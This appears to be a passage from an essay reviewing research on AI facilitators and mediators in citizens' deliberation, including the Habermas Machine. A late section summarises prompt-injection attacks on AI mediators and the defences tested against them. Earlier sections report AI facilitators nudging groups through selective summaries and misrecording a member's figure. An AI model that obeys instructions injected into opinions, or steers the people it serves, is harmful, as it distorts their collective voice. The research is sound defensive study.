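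The researchers base their explanation on the transcripts, in which the facilitators often repeated members' proposals, including unusual ones. This repetition could make an outlying figure look like a serious option.

Suppose five members of an assembly are discussing how close to death a patient must be to qualify for assisted dying. Four say six months, or about 26 weeks, and one says two weeks. A facilitator reports that proposals range from two weeks to six months and asks whether something in between might work. The report is accurate, but it gives one person's figure as much weight as the other four combined. The midpoint of the range is 14 weeks, while the average of the five proposals is about 21 and the majority's choice is 26.

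In one of the published transcripts, three members were dividing money between two animal charities and one for orphans. Bear suggested 40/40/20. Alligator had chosen 50/50/0 but added, "I can definitely change". Gemini restated both splits and asked whether there was room for the orphans. Bear then offered to move to 50/50/0, Gemini put that split to the group, and all three accepted it less than 90 seconds after Alligator mentioned it. These members liked animals and might have chosen that split anyway. Even so, Gemini mentioned that the orphans would get zero in four consecutive messages before it announced the result.

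A summary can also be wrong. In another transcript, GPT-5 mini, the facilitator, kept a running average of three members' proposals. One member, Swan, had asked for 20% for the rainforest charity and repeated the figure near the end, but the facilitator entered it as 40%. Its last proposal therefore gave the charity 21% instead of 14%, and time ran out four seconds later. Three people can catch such a mistake if they have a minute to check the figures.

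Repetition can't fully explain the shifts, though, because the largest one occurred with the facilitator designed to ask questions. Questions can also influence a group's choices. A facilitator that asks for reasons whenever a group agrees quickly may discourage members from choices they find hard to defend aloud. Nobody has tested that explanation.

The discussions also lasted only five minutes. A longer one might give members time to correct a slanted summary, or it might give the facilitator more chances to repeat it. The experiments had no human facilitator for comparison, so they can't show whether a person would have steered less.

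### Drawing out what members know

AI facilitators are more clearly useful when group members hold different information. Psychologists study this situation with "hidden profile" tasks, in which each member gets only some of the facts about several options. The best option becomes clear only when members combine their facts, but groups tend to discuss mainly what everyone already knows.

*Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues, 2026; first released in August 2025) tested 281 groups of five on such a task. Each group had ten minutes to choose one of three fictional cities for a sporting event. Some groups had no help, and some saw a single message asking them to share information. The others had a facilitator, either an additional participant with brief instructions or GPT-4o, which posted every 90 seconds.

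Groups facilitated by GPT-4o brought up 2.9 more of the 30 facts than groups without help and 2.5 more than groups with a human facilitator. Every member contributed a new fact in 61% of the GPT-4o groups, compared with 47% of the human-led groups and 39% of those without help. One likely reason is that the AI addressed members by name in 68% of its messages, compared with 25% for the human facilitators. Some members appreciated this, but one felt "singled out". Participants also found the AI more distracting than the human.

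The extra facts did not improve the decisions. The best city was chosen by 23% of the GPT-4o groups, 30% of the human-led groups and 31% of those without help, and these differences could easily be due to chance. If the GPT-4o groups had added up the good and bad points they mentioned, 63% would have chosen correctly. Each member's own facts had favoured the same wrong city, and the groups seem to have stuck with that first impression.

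Córdova and colleagues obtained a better result. They gave 138 groups of three a hiring task with three candidates, each rated on ten attributes. All members saw four of each candidate's ratings, and each member privately saw two more. The correct candidate was the one with the most "exceptional" ratings. Only 32.6% of groups chose correctly without a facilitator, compared with 56.5% with one, whether it wrote to the whole group or to each member privately. With only 46 groups per condition, the true improvement could be much smaller or larger.

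The later facilitator used a newer model, GPT-5, and could adapt its timing. The hiring task was also easier, because members started out favouring different candidates and so had no shared first impression to overcome. They also knew the exact rule for picking the winner and could earn a bonus for getting it right. The two experiments therefore can't show whether better timing explains the different results.

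### Why a right answer matters

Several features that helped in the hiring task have no counterpart in a question of values. The summariser had instructions to count each candidate's "exceptional" ratings, so a good summary nearly gave the answer. Nobody can add up the arguments about assisted dying that way, because assembly members disagree about how much each one should count. The facilitator for the whole group also knew which member held which kind of information, though not the ratings themselves, whereas an assembly's organisers rarely know, for example, which member has nursed a dying parent.

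Córdova and colleagues counted a decision as correct only if all three members voted for the right candidate. Facilitation more than quadrupled the odds of a unanimous vote, and members posted nearly 60% more messages agreeing with a choice. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from persuading the last holdout. Persuading a holdout who was wrong improved the decision in the hiring task, but in a discussion of assisted dying, the holdout may understand all the facts and simply give more weight to the protection of life.

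Errors are also easier to detect when there is a right answer. If a facilitator had pushed groups towards the wrong candidate, their accuracy would have fallen and the researchers would have noticed. When a facilitator pushes a group towards one moral view, researchers have no correct answer to check the result against, and they could mistake high agreement for success.

However, questions of value also involve facts. One member may know how hospices are staffed, and another may know what a new law would require of doctors. An AI facilitator could help by drawing out this knowledge. It seems reasonable to use one while a group is collecting facts and experiences, and to switch it off when members start weighing them.

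### Seeking common ground or raising missing views

*Consensus or Diversity?*, by Xia, Wang and colleagues, compared two roles for an AI in discussions of Dutch climate policy. In one role, the AI looked for common ground. In the other, it looked for a viewpoint the group had not mentioned, chose a fictional character who held it and argued that character's case with evidence. The researchers had built the characters from a national survey of more than 12,000 people. The AI intervened five times in each 15-minute discussion.

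With the common-ground version, two of the four groups moved further in the direction they already leaned. The shift was clearest in a group where three of the four members had started opposed to the policy. With the missing-views version, most groups became more moderate. This fits the idea that groups become more extreme when their available arguments mostly favor one side, since a summary of common ground only repeats arguments the group already has.

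With only 16 participants, all students on one master's course, the study is too small to be conclusive. It also included no discussions without AI, so it can't show whether either version made a difference. Like the Finnish moderators, an AI that always argues against the group's leaning may just be steering people towards the middle.

Chwalisz and colleagues object to replacing people's testimony with simulated stakeholders. They point to Ireland's assembly on abortion, where members heard from people whose lives the law had affected. An assembly could instead have the AI name a missing viewpoint and then invite a person who holds it.

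### Who would agree to take part

An AI facilitator can also affect who takes part. For *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025) surveyed 1,850 people in Germany. Each person read descriptions of six tasks in running a deliberation, such as summarising the discussion or detecting disruption. Three of the tasks were randomly assigned to humans and three to AI. After each description, respondents said how interested they would be in taking part and rated the likely quality of the deliberation.

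Interest was 0.30 points lower when an AI did the task, on a scale where the average answer was 3.95. The drop was small, about 15% of a standard deviation, but statistically clear. Expected quality fell by a similar number of points. People particularly disliked AI for summarising and organising arguments, the tasks that its supporters consider most promising, but rated it about the same as humans for fact-checking.

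People were answering a hypothetical question, so their answers don't show how many would refuse a real invitation. Experience may also change people's minds. Participants in the charity experiments preferred having an AI facilitator after trying one, although people who sign up for online studies may be more comfortable with software than most. Alsobay and colleagues found that people tended to prefer whatever kind of facilitation they had just experienced.

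The drop in interest was clear among AI sceptics but small or absent among people who saw large benefits and few risks in AI. An assembly with an AI facilitator might therefore over-represent people who trust AI, and the usual quotas for age, sex and education would not correct for this. In the Talk2AI study, such people reported being influenced most by their conversations with AI. Organisers could add a quota for attitudes to AI, or promise in the invitation that anyone may choose a table with a human facilitator. However, letting participants choose would sort the tables by attitude and spoil any comparison between them.

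### The skills that members might lose

In a broader objection, Chwalisz and colleagues argue that an assembly makes citizens more capable as well as producing recommendations. They describe seven "deliberative muscles", including reasoning, dialogue and the ability to facilitate, which grow with practice and weaken without it. Some tools build a skill that remains after people put them away, as an abacus does for arithmetic, while others do the work for people and leave them less able to do it themselves.

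On this view, members lose almost no practice when an AI transcribes or translates. They lose some when it drafts a summary, but that may be worthwhile if they then question and revise the draft. Handing an AI the facilitation, or the work of making sense of what the group said, removes the activity that makes the event deliberation. One practitioner told the team that clustering ideas into themes "is the heart of the process", and others had felt the energy leave the room when an AI did it.

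The argument is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. Chwalisz and three colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Liu and co-workers, in which people given ten minutes of AI help with mathematics and reading did worse once the help stopped. That setting is quite different from a weekend of group discussion. Chwalisz and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have not tested many of these tools and that their own reasoning is often from principle. One of the four runs Dembrane, whose software the paper uses as an example of good practice.

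The second charity experiment allows a rough check of whether working with an AI facilitator weakens a group's ability to reach agreement without one. Groups that had an AI facilitator in the first two rounds and none in the last increased their agreement by 32.9 points in that last round, compared with 25.1 points for groups that began without a facilitator. Two short rounds with an AI therefore did no visible damage to this ability, though practice could have hidden a loss. Reaching agreement is also only a small part of deliberating well.

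Supporters of AI facilitation reply that human facilitators are scarce and expensive. Alsobay and colleagues looked up 316 American meeting facilitators and found that most of the middle half charged between $1,500 and $3,000 a day. At those rates, facilitators for 15 tables would cost $22,500 to $45,000 a day. Parisi and colleagues add that short meetings almost never have a facilitator, so even a slightly useful AI could help. If cheap facilitation let a thousand villages hold discussions they would otherwise never have, more people might practise deliberating, even if each practised a little less.

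That reply is persuasive for the village meeting but much weaker for a national assembly with a budget of several million euros, where the AI would replace trained people. Chwalisz and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the AI sends private prompts to inexperienced human facilitators, who gradually learn to manage without them. This would also help protect an assembly from the AI's supplier, because members and staff who can run a discussion themselves can switch the system off if they stop trusting it.

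### Limits on an AI facilitator's role

One possible safeguard is to restrict the AI to managing the discussion process. Alsobay and colleagues distinguish process interventions, such as keeping time and inviting quiet members to speak, from content interventions, which add judgements or new arguments. In the charity experiments, GPT-5 mini received only a brief instruction and opened one discussion by offering three ready-made splits, labelling one "urgent need". A ban on proposing options would have prohibited this, and reviewers could easily check the log for breaches.

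But an AI limited to process can still steer a group through its summaries, which usually count as process. A strict ban on content would also stop the AI from playing devil's advocate or raising missing views, both of which may protect a one-sided group. A sensible exception would let the AI raise missing arguments only from a list that both camps had approved, the same rule that seems reasonable for human facilitators.

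Another safeguard is to forbid summaries unless members ask for one. When they do, the AI should list every proposal with the number of people who support it, so that one person's figure doesn't seem to have the support of half the group. This would reduce the risk from repetition, though probably not the risk from slanted questions. It could also hurt performance, since nearly all the facilitated groups in the hiring task received a summary, which may have contributed to their success. The ban therefore makes most sense once a group has moved from collecting facts to weighing them.

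A person could also approve each message before the group sees it. None of these experiments tested that, and it would be hard to do live. In the first charity experiment, Gemini posted about six messages in five minutes, often within ten seconds of a member's comment. A careful reviewer would take longer, and the conversation would move on. Approval suits slower work better, as at a 40-person citizens' assembly in Esch-sur-Alzette, Luxembourg, where members deliberated in seven languages. Facilitators reviewed AI summaries of the day before members received them in their own languages. The reviewer can also introduce a slant, so organisers should keep the AI's draft alongside the approved version.

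Organisers could also assign different models to tables at random and change them between sessions, as Parisi and colleagues did between rounds in their first experiment, so that no single supplier influences every table throughout. However, this limits bias better than it detects it. The difference between five tables using one model and five using another might have to reach about 11 points to be distinguishable from chance, as with two camps of human facilitators. A shift of 5.5 points, like the one against the Global Fund for Women, would usually go undetected.

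The charity experiments could detect a shift of that size because they involved hundreds of groups. Before an assembly, an organiser could run a similar test by having many groups of volunteers discuss the assembly's question, some with the AI and some without, and comparing their final opinions. The groups without the AI are essential because models trained on similar text may all lean the same way. For the same reason, some tables at the assembly should have human facilitators.

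## AI systems that write the group's conclusions

After a discussion, someone has to write down what the group concluded. An AI mediator can do this by turning participants' separate opinions into a group statement, a text offered as the group's shared position. The English jurors wrote their own one-page statement, but an AI mediator could have written it for them. Members can argue with a slanted summary while the discussion continues, but ministers and newspapers may read only the group statement, even if it is slanted.

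The best-known AI mediator is Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested it with 5,734 people in the UK (*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, 2024).

### How the Habermas Machine works

Groups of about five people considered questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Members never spoke to each other. Each had five minutes to write a private opinion, and these opinions averaged 65 words.

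One LLM read all the opinions and wrote 16 candidate statements. A smaller model, trained on earlier participants' rankings, predicted how each member would rank the 16. The software counted these predicted rankings as votes and kept the winning statement. It repeated the process until it had four winners, which the members then ranked themselves.

Members then privately criticised the top-ranked statement. The machine used the critiques to write new candidates and ran the predicted election again. Members ranked the revised versions, then chose between the winning original and the winning revision. The process took about 15 minutes per question. Participants knew that an algorithm had written the statements.

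*AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) points out that the machine infers members' preferences at the first stage instead of asking for them. This spares members from ranking 64 texts, which hardly anyone would want to do, but it also means that the machine discards most of the texts before any member sees them.

### A worked election

Suppose five members of an assembly have written opinions on assisted dying, and the machine has produced three candidate statements:

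- **A:** The law should let doctors help terminally ill people to die.
- **B:** The law should stay as it is, and the government should spend more on palliative care.
- **C:** We agree that palliative care needs more money. We disagree about assisted dying, for the following reasons.

Farah and Greg would rank them A, C, B. Ivan and Julia would rank them B, C, A. Hana would rank them C, A, B.

The machine counts the votes by the Schulze method, which compares the statements in pairs. *The Schulze Method of Voting* (Schulze, 2018) lists the Wikimedia Foundation and the Debian software project among the method's users. The table shows the three contests with accurate predictions and with two kinds of error.

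| Contest | Accurate predictions | The model misreads Hana | Greg exaggerates |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | A wins 3–2 | A wins 3–2 | A wins 3–2 |
| A against C | C wins 3–2 | A wins 3–2 | C wins 3–2 |
| B against C | C wins 3–2 | C wins 3–2 | B wins 3–2 |
| Result | C | A | Three-way tie |

If the model predicts accurately, C wins both its contests, although only Hana likes it best. Now suppose Hana wrote mostly about her mother's painful death, and the model wrongly predicts that she would put A first. That predicted vote decides the contest between A and C, so A wins. Nobody has changed their mind, but the group's statement now endorses a law that two members reject.

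Greg could deliberately influence the result. He really ranks C second, but he could write that leaving the question open would be worse than keeping the ban. The model would then predict that he ranks the statements A, B, C. C would lose to B, and the results would form a circle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

The Schulze method resolves circles by comparing chains of wins, and a chain is only as strong as its weakest win. Suppose that in a group of 100, A beats B by 60 to 40, B beats C by 70 to 30, and C beats A by 55 to 45. The chain from A through B to C has a strength of 60, while C's direct win over A has a strength of 55, so A finishes above C. A also finishes above B, because its direct win has a strength of 60 and the chain from B through C to A has a strength of 55. In Greg's group, every win is 3–2, so all the chains are equally strong and the statements tie. If the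 software breaks ties at random, Greg has raised A's chance of winning from zero to one in three.

In the real system, members ranked the shortlist themselves and could still reject A, but they couldn't choose C if the predicted election had already eliminated it.

### Letting a minority block a statement

The Schulze method lets a majority of three override a minority of two. Chooi, Gölz and colleagues argue in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) that this makes it a poor tool for finding common ground. They propose a standard called the proportional veto core, under which a minority can block a statement if the share of alternatives that all its members prefer to that statement is larger than the share of the group outside the minority.

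Ivan and Julia are 40% of the group, which leaves 60% outside. They both prefer B and C, two of the three candidates (67%), to A. They can block A because 67% is more than 60%. Supporters of legalisation can block B by the same calculation, but nobody can block C. This remains true when the model misreads Hana and when Greg exaggerates, so in this example the standard protects the group from both errors.

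However, this method would let Ivan and Julia block A even if the other three sincerely preferred it, which suits a search for common ground better than a decision about the law. The result also depends on who writes the list of candidates. If the LLM had written three versions of A, Ivan and Julia would prefer only two of the five candidates (40%) to the version of A they disliked least, so they could no longer block every version. The Schulze method is better here, because exact copies of a statement don't affect its result.

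The experiments in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* used artificial voters, each based on a written persona. In each run, 100 voters ranked 100 statements, and each voting rule was applied to a sample of 20 of those voters and 20 of those statements. The Schulze method sometimes chose statements that fell well short of the standard. ChatGPT supplied the voters' preferences, so the experiments can't show how often this would happen with people.

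### What the 2024 experiments found

Tessler and colleagues compared the machine with human mediators by recruiting 75 groups of six and picking one member of each at random to mediate. The mediators had some training and earned a bonus whenever the group preferred their statement. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. The machine's statements were longer, at 126 words against 105, but participants still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but their ratings showed no significant difference between machine and human statements in whether they summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority's view.

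This is a modest advantage over amateurs, and it doesn't show how the machine would compare with a professional who had listened to the group for a weekend.

The researchers measured agreement by subtracting the share of members on the smaller side from the share on the larger side, so a 4–1 split scores 60 and a 3–2 split scores 20. After participants had discussed three questions through the machine, the average score was about eight points higher. In one set of groups, the share that were unanimous rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Groups whose members only read and rated each other's opinions did not converge.

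An exploratory analysis found similar convergence in the rounds where a human mediator's statement had beaten the AI's, so seeing a good joint statement may matter more than who wrote it.

To measure how much weight each side received, the researchers used software to place every opinion and statement on a line from disagreement to agreement. On average, 29% of a group was in the minority. Minority opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 after the critiques. The researchers suggest that the minority criticised the first statement because it appealed to the majority.

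This is encouraging, but the measure is rough. An opinion's position on the line explained only 41% of the variation in its writer's rating of the issue. A statement can also include a minority's arguments but omit its main demand. As Chooi and colleagues point out, a good average doesn't guarantee protection for the minority in any particular group.

The last test was an online assembly of 200 people who resembled the UK population. They met for an hour a week for three weeks and discussed nine questions without hearing any witnesses. On five of them, opinion tended to move in the same direction across groups. Support for reducing the prison population rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter from 39% to 51%, but opinions on Brexit did not change.

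Groups that received more statements leaning towards agreement were not significantly more likely to move towards agreement (p = 0.15). The researchers conclude that bias in the AI did not cause the shifts. That conclusion is too strong, because the estimated link was positive and the data can't rule out a modest effect. The test would also miss a slant that every group's statements shared, and the assembly had no comparison group that considered the same questions without the AI.

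### Uses since 2024

Later researchers have mostly reused the 2024 data, adapted the method or simulated voters, so the comparison with human mediators still seems to rest on the original experiment. Some accounts also overstate its results. For example, Gudiño-Rosero (2026), in the doctoral thesis *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, reports that raters found the machine's statements better at reflecting minority viewpoints, when in fact the raters found no significant difference.

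The thesis also describes Israeli–Palestinian peace dialogues in which LLMs cut the time needed from months to hours. Between 84% and 96% of participants agreed with statements such as a call for an immediate ceasefire and the release of hostages. This shows that AI can help people who are willing to join a peace dialogue find shared demands quickly, but the agreement figures don't cover people who would refuse to join.

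Other projects automate more of the process. *Habermolt* (2026) observes that AI mediators save work for organisers but not for participants, who must still read, write and come back as the discussion develops. It proposes delegating the deliberation to AI representatives. *From Divergence to Consensus* (2025) describes an earlier system in which GPT-3 generated and evaluated the opinions without human input. Such systems may help predict where a group could agree, but they are a poor substitute for a mini-public, because members examine their values by reading, writing and returning to the discussion.

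### When agreement is the goal

The main objection to the Habermas Machine is to its aim of producing agreement. Its designers wrote that Habermas expected rational people to reach agreement if they deliberated under ideal conditions. Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, replies that Habermas asked people to be open to agreement and accepted that they might not reach it. Members of a real group can discover that their positions are irreconcilable, but the machine's procedure can't end that way because it always returns a winning text. Its participants also never meet, so they can't question one another about the reasons behind that text.

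Suppose three members believe that the choice to die belongs to the patient, and two believe that nobody may take part in a killing. All five might endorse a statement that dignity and compassion should guide end-of-life care. Each side can read its own view into that statement, and a minister could quote it to support either a law that allows assisted dying or one that bans it. The statement would get a high endorsement score, but the members would not have learned where they disagree.

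High endorsement can also make conformity look like reflection. Participants in the 2024 experiments said at the end of 60% of rounds that their view had not changed. Yet in 67% of rounds, they said that the final group statement expressed their current view better than their own original opinion did. Many may have thought the statement was just better written. But some may have accepted its position because it was fluent and presented as their group's view, after they had spent several minutes helping to improve it.

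People who saw a text presented as the group's view converged, while those who only read each other's opinions did not, even though they saw everyone's actual reasons. Either a good synthesis of the arguments or group pressure would produce that difference, so the comparison doesn't establish which one caused it.

According to MINT Research's *Letter in Science* (2025), the philosophers Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg argue that participants may also trust the machine because they misunderstand design choices such as the ranking method. Someone who thinks the machine is objective may not realise that, in a group of five, three predicted votes can outweigh the other two.

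Palomo Hernández is less convincing on the machine's standard of fairness. Palomo Hernández criticises the machine for maximising the group's average expected agreement, but that describes a 2022 version. The 2024 version uses rankings instead, which stops one member's very strong feelings from outweighing another's milder ones.

Tessler, Evans and colleagues, who designed the system, reply to the broader objection in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (2026). They write that common ground doesn't have to mean shared belief. It can be a set of points that people accept for the sake of the conversation, or a statement that the group agrees on one thing and disagrees on another. The machine's texts are proposals, which members can criticise or reject. The designers add that participants in the 2024 experiments almost never reported unwanted pressure to adopt a viewpoint.

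This reply shows that the method can record disagreement, as in statement C, but not that it usually will. The designers trained the machine to write statements that people endorse, and they acknowledge that nothing in the 2024 version ensured diverse candidate statements. A voting rule can't select a statement that mentions the conflict if none of the candidates do. The survey answers about pressure are only mildly reassuring, because people can be influenced without noticing it.

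### Opinions written to control the machine

A participant can also try to control the group statement by writing instructions to the AI in the space meant for an opinion. Security researchers call this prompt injection. It can work because an LLM receives its operator's instructions and the participants' opinions together as text, so it may follow a participant's sentence as if it were an instruction.

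Gudiño-Rosero tested such attacks on opinions from the Habermas Machine experiments, using 62 policy questions and seven small or inexpensive LLMs. In each test, an attack replaced one member's opinion, and the LLM wrote a group statement. A classifier labelled the statement as agreeing, disagreeing or ambiguous, and Gudiño-Rosero compared this label with the label for the statement written without the attack.

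Some attacks told the system to abandon its task, while others imitated a finished answer and then introduced a new task. The most effective attacks gave direct orders or claimed that the group could never agree. Emotional appeals, false authorities and invented statistics were less effective.

Evenly divided groups, where a mediator is most useful, were also the most vulnerable to attack. Attacks in favour of the policy turned 79% of ambiguous statements into agreement, and attacks against it turned 49% into disagreement.

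Gudiño-Rosero then added defences to one of the models, Llama 3.1 8B, in three stages:

| Defences | Share of statements whose label changed |
|---|---|
| None | 57.9% |
| A separate AI detects attacks and deletes them | 47.7% |
| The system also reduces each opinion to a position and a short list of reasons | 41.6% |
| Extra training also teaches the model to count the positions before it writes | 20.2% |

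The first figure probably overstates the attacks' damage. The detector caught 99.3% of them and wrongly flagged no genuine opinions, yet nearly half the labels still changed. Each attack had replaced a real opinion, and losing that opinion could change the result in a closely divided group. Small models can also be inconsistent. The attacks clearly had some effect, since the two kinds pushed statements in opposite directions, but a comparison with harmless replacement texts would give a better estimate of how large that effect was.

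For groups that want common ground, the extra training might undo the additional weight that minorities gain through their critiques, because it teaches the model to match the majority's position. The full set of defences also changed about 15% of statements when there was no attack. According to the thesis, attackers will study any published detector and find ways around it.

None of these tests used the Habermas Machine, where members vote on the statements and could reject one that an attacker had hijacked. The machine also predicts how members would vote on 16 candidate statements, but this might offer less protection because one attack could affect all 16. In an assembly of 150 people, staff can read every submission before the AI does. That is probably the best defence available, but it would be very expensive in a consultation with 50,000 responses.

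Someone reading the submissions would not catch Greg, because his exaggeration looks like an ordinary opinion. Tessler and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that the machine relies on people being sincere, and that some may learn with practice to manipulate it.

### Minority views in large consultations

Five people can easily compare a group statement with their own opinions, but when a statement summarises thousands of responses, almost nobody can tell what is missing. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) collected written opinions from 300 Americans on each of ten questions and benchmarked 18 LLMs at summarising them. The summaries tended to under-represent minority positions, and the order of the opinions in the input affected the results. Another AI model scored the summaries, so the findings depend on how well that model detects missing views.

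*Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025) found partisan bias in AI summaries of parliamentary debates. It came mainly from leaving out what speakers said, and less from misrepresenting them, so a fact-checker would miss most of the bias.

Bias can also enter before summarising begins. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) tested LLMs from several popular families and found that they systematically pushed texts on contested topics in particular directions when drafting or improving them. If many participants used the same writing assistant, even a fair summary of their submissions could misrepresent what they think.

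The designers of the Habermas Machine worry that a system seeking endorsement from thousands of people may produce short, bland statements with little content. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) supports the technology but shares the concern about false consensus. It recommends judging such systems by the quality of the deliberation instead of user satisfaction.

Tessler and colleagues suggest writing the group's statement in stages. A thousand residents would sit at 100 virtual tables of ten, and the machine would write a statement for each table. It would then combine the statements from every ten tables into one, and finally combine the resulting ten statements into a single text. People could inspect the text at every stage, and an attack at one table would at first affect only that table.

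But staging can also erase a minority's view. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 residents share a concern and sit at random tables. If a table's statement includes the concern only when at least two of its ten members raise it, about nine of the 100 tables will include it. If the clusters follow the same rule, about two of the ten will include it. Whether it reaches the final statement then depends largely on who happened to sit together. Organisers could prevent this by carrying a count of each view's supporters from one stage to the next.

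The order effect is easier to test. Organisers can shuffle the responses, run the summary several times and look for views that appear in some versions but not in others.

### Safeguards for group statements

The designers suggest showing participants their predicted rankings and letting them correct mistakes. In the worked election, Hana could move C above A in a few seconds. Checking all 16 candidates would take longer, so members might check only the closest contests. These corrections would protect the group from the model's errors, but not from a member like Greg.

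A dissenting statement protects members who reject the final text. They should write it themselves, because an AI summary could soften their objections again. Organisers could publish both texts together, with the number of people who support each. Some members may stop looking for agreement once they know they can publish a dissent. Zaghouani (2026), in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, proposes a milder version, in which every statement includes a line listing the remaining conflicts.

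Another possibility is to publish several drafts instead of choosing one. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* describes a method called generative social choice, which produces a set of statements that together represent the group. If 100 members get five statements, each statement should represent about 20 people, so a minority of ten might still have none. A set of statements gives a more accurate picture of a divided assembly, but a government can more easily quote only the one it likes.

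Zaghouani also wants software to trace each clause to the opinions behind it. The software would look for opinions that resemble the clause, then remove one and generate the text again to see whether the clause changes. Members could challenge a clause that misrepresented them, and people would have to approve the final version. Nobody has yet tested this design. LLMs often word things differently from one run to the next, so the software would have to repeat each removal many times to show that an opinion had affected the clause. In a small group, tracing could also reveal who wrote what, unless each member could see only the links to their own opinions.

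The simplest check is probably to put a statement written by members on the ballot beside the AI's. In the 2024 comparison with human mediators, the nearest thing to a test of this, participants preferred the human's statement 44% of the time, although an amateur had written it in a few minutes. A ballot with only the AI's statement would have left out the one they preferred in those cases. Members should write their statement before they see the AI's, so that they don't adopt its framing, and the ballot should not show who wrote each statement.

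## Separation, secrecy and time

Members who write their own statement and vote on it fairly may still bring in views that an outsider planted between weekends. Organisers can make this harder by keeping members away from outsiders, hiding how they talk and vote, and giving them time to think again. Each of these measures also takes something useful away from members.

### Decoupling deliberation from competition

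The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano makes the most ambitious proposal for separation, which is to "decouple" deliberation from competition. He uses "deliberation" to mean working out what we want by learning, talking and resolving disagreements. Competition includes making money, running political campaigns and fighting wars. He fears that competition rewards the ideas that spread best, whether or not people would accept them after careful thought, and that AI will speed up competition.

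He imagines two rivals, Alice and Bob. To pause their rivalry until they know what they want, they would have to stop anything that might give one of them an advantage later, including ordinary economic growth. Instead, each could have a trusted AI system earn money and guard their interests while they think at their own pace. Once Alice knows what she wants, she tells her AI how to use what it has gained. If the AI systems shield their owners well enough, the rivalry has little effect on what either of them concludes. A citizens' assembly attempts something similar on a small scale, since the campaigns over assisted dying continue while its members think.

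Christiano admits that persuasion is hard to handle under this plan. Alice needs to talk to Bob, who knows things she doesn't and may have the best argument for a view she rejects. But Bob can use the same conversation to filter the facts or play on her fears. Each also has a motive to become cleverer faster than the other, even if both would rather develop slowly.

Christiano suggests Alice and Bob could deliberate apart, perhaps for a very long time, and then meet again. Bob couldn't manipulate Alice in the meantime, but she couldn't learn from him either, and one of them might return as an enemy. Alternatively, they could agree early not to race ahead or use certain kinds of manipulation. They would then have to define manipulation, which brings back the dispute over true but selective facts. Christiano expects the result to be messy and doesn't think full decoupling is possible.

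He also points out that a fair agreement is easier to reach before anyone knows who will win. Organisers of a mini-public could therefore ask both camps to settle the rules for contacting members before the lottery, when neither knows which way the members will lean.

Wei Dai, a computer scientist whose comments shaped much of Christiano's thinking on persuasion, worries that competition may have kept deliberation sound. Societies that judged evidence poorly have sometimes lost out to others, and without that pressure their habits might last. People also adopt beliefs partly to show loyalty or intelligence, so beliefs can drift as fashions do. Neither Dai nor Christiano had data on how much harm bad deliberation could do, but Dai guessed that humanity could lose well over half of its future's potential value. Christiano guessed a loss of about 10% from mistakes that the wisest living people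 could avoid, and another 10% from mistakes that are harder to avoid.

Dai's worry applies to assemblies too. Members who know that doctors, lawyers and voters will attack a weak recommendation have a reason to get it right, and complete isolation would weaken that reason.

### A trusted AI as a filter

Christiano has also imagined AI systems that read a person's incoming messages before she does and warn her about their intended effect. Dai asked how such a filter could detect an attacker whose AI is instructed to convert her to some ideology and chats pleasantly with her about ethics for months.

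Christiano replied that recognising manipulation takes about as much skill as producing it. The clearest case is an attacker whose AI drafts many natural replies and sends the one it expects to persuade the target most. A defender with an equally good AI can make the same prediction about the reply they receive. The large British study used such a system, and anyone with a copy of its scoring model could have scored the replies they received.

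Suppose honest replies to a member's questions shift her support for assisted dying by zero points on average, with a standard deviation of 2 points. If the attacker picks the strongest of twelve such replies, it will typically shift her support by about 3.3 points. One such reply is weak evidence of manipulation, because about one honest reply in twenty pushes her at least as far in that direction. But fewer than one in a thousand sets of four honest replies would average 3.3 points or more, so if four replies do, the filter could warn her that her correspondent's replies keep pushing her the same way.

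The calculation depends on honest replies averaging zero. If the better arguments favour legalisation, an honest correspondent's replies will also lean that way. The attacker can compare the reply he sent with the eleven he rejected, but the defender never sees those eleven. Christiano accepts this limit but thinks it matters mainly when the right conclusion depends on things that other people know and the defender doesn't, which is the normal situation in an assembly.

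Dai's main objection is that a message may contain a philosophical mistake that neither the member nor her AI can detect. The filter might correctly predict that an argument about dignity will shift her view by three points, yet be unable to judge whether it should. The filter may also be less capable than the AI writing the messages, since a lobby may pay for a newer model than the organisers can afford. And the lobby needs only one route to a member, while the filter has to cover them all.

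A filter can also steer people's views. Dai considered one that learns what a person would naturally write and flags anything unusual as a sign of manipulation. A woman who had changed her mind without being manipulated would then look suspicious, and her friends' filters might block her when she tried to explain why. Moral progress would depend on what the filters predicted people would think. *Risks from AI persuasion* describes a related danger, in which people who fear manipulation by someone else's AI let in only material that fits their own ideology.

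An assembly could reasonably use a filter to label threats, factual errors and one-sided patterns, as long as members can still read everything. It shouldn't let a filter remove moral arguments without members knowing.

### What juries show about isolation

Courts have long separated jurors from outside influence. When a court sequesters a jury, it houses them away from home and controls their contact with family, friends and the news. This shields them from press coverage and makes tampering harder. It may also bring the jurors closer together, which can help them talk.

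New York used to require jury sequestration in criminal cases and spent about $4 million a year on it. *Through the Eyes of the Juror* lists sequestration among the extra sources of stress in notorious trials, along with publicity and disturbing evidence. Angry or anxious jurors may judge badly, so isolation can damage the deliberation it is supposed to protect. The benefit of sequestration is harder to measure, because nobody can know what verdict the same jurors would have reached without it.

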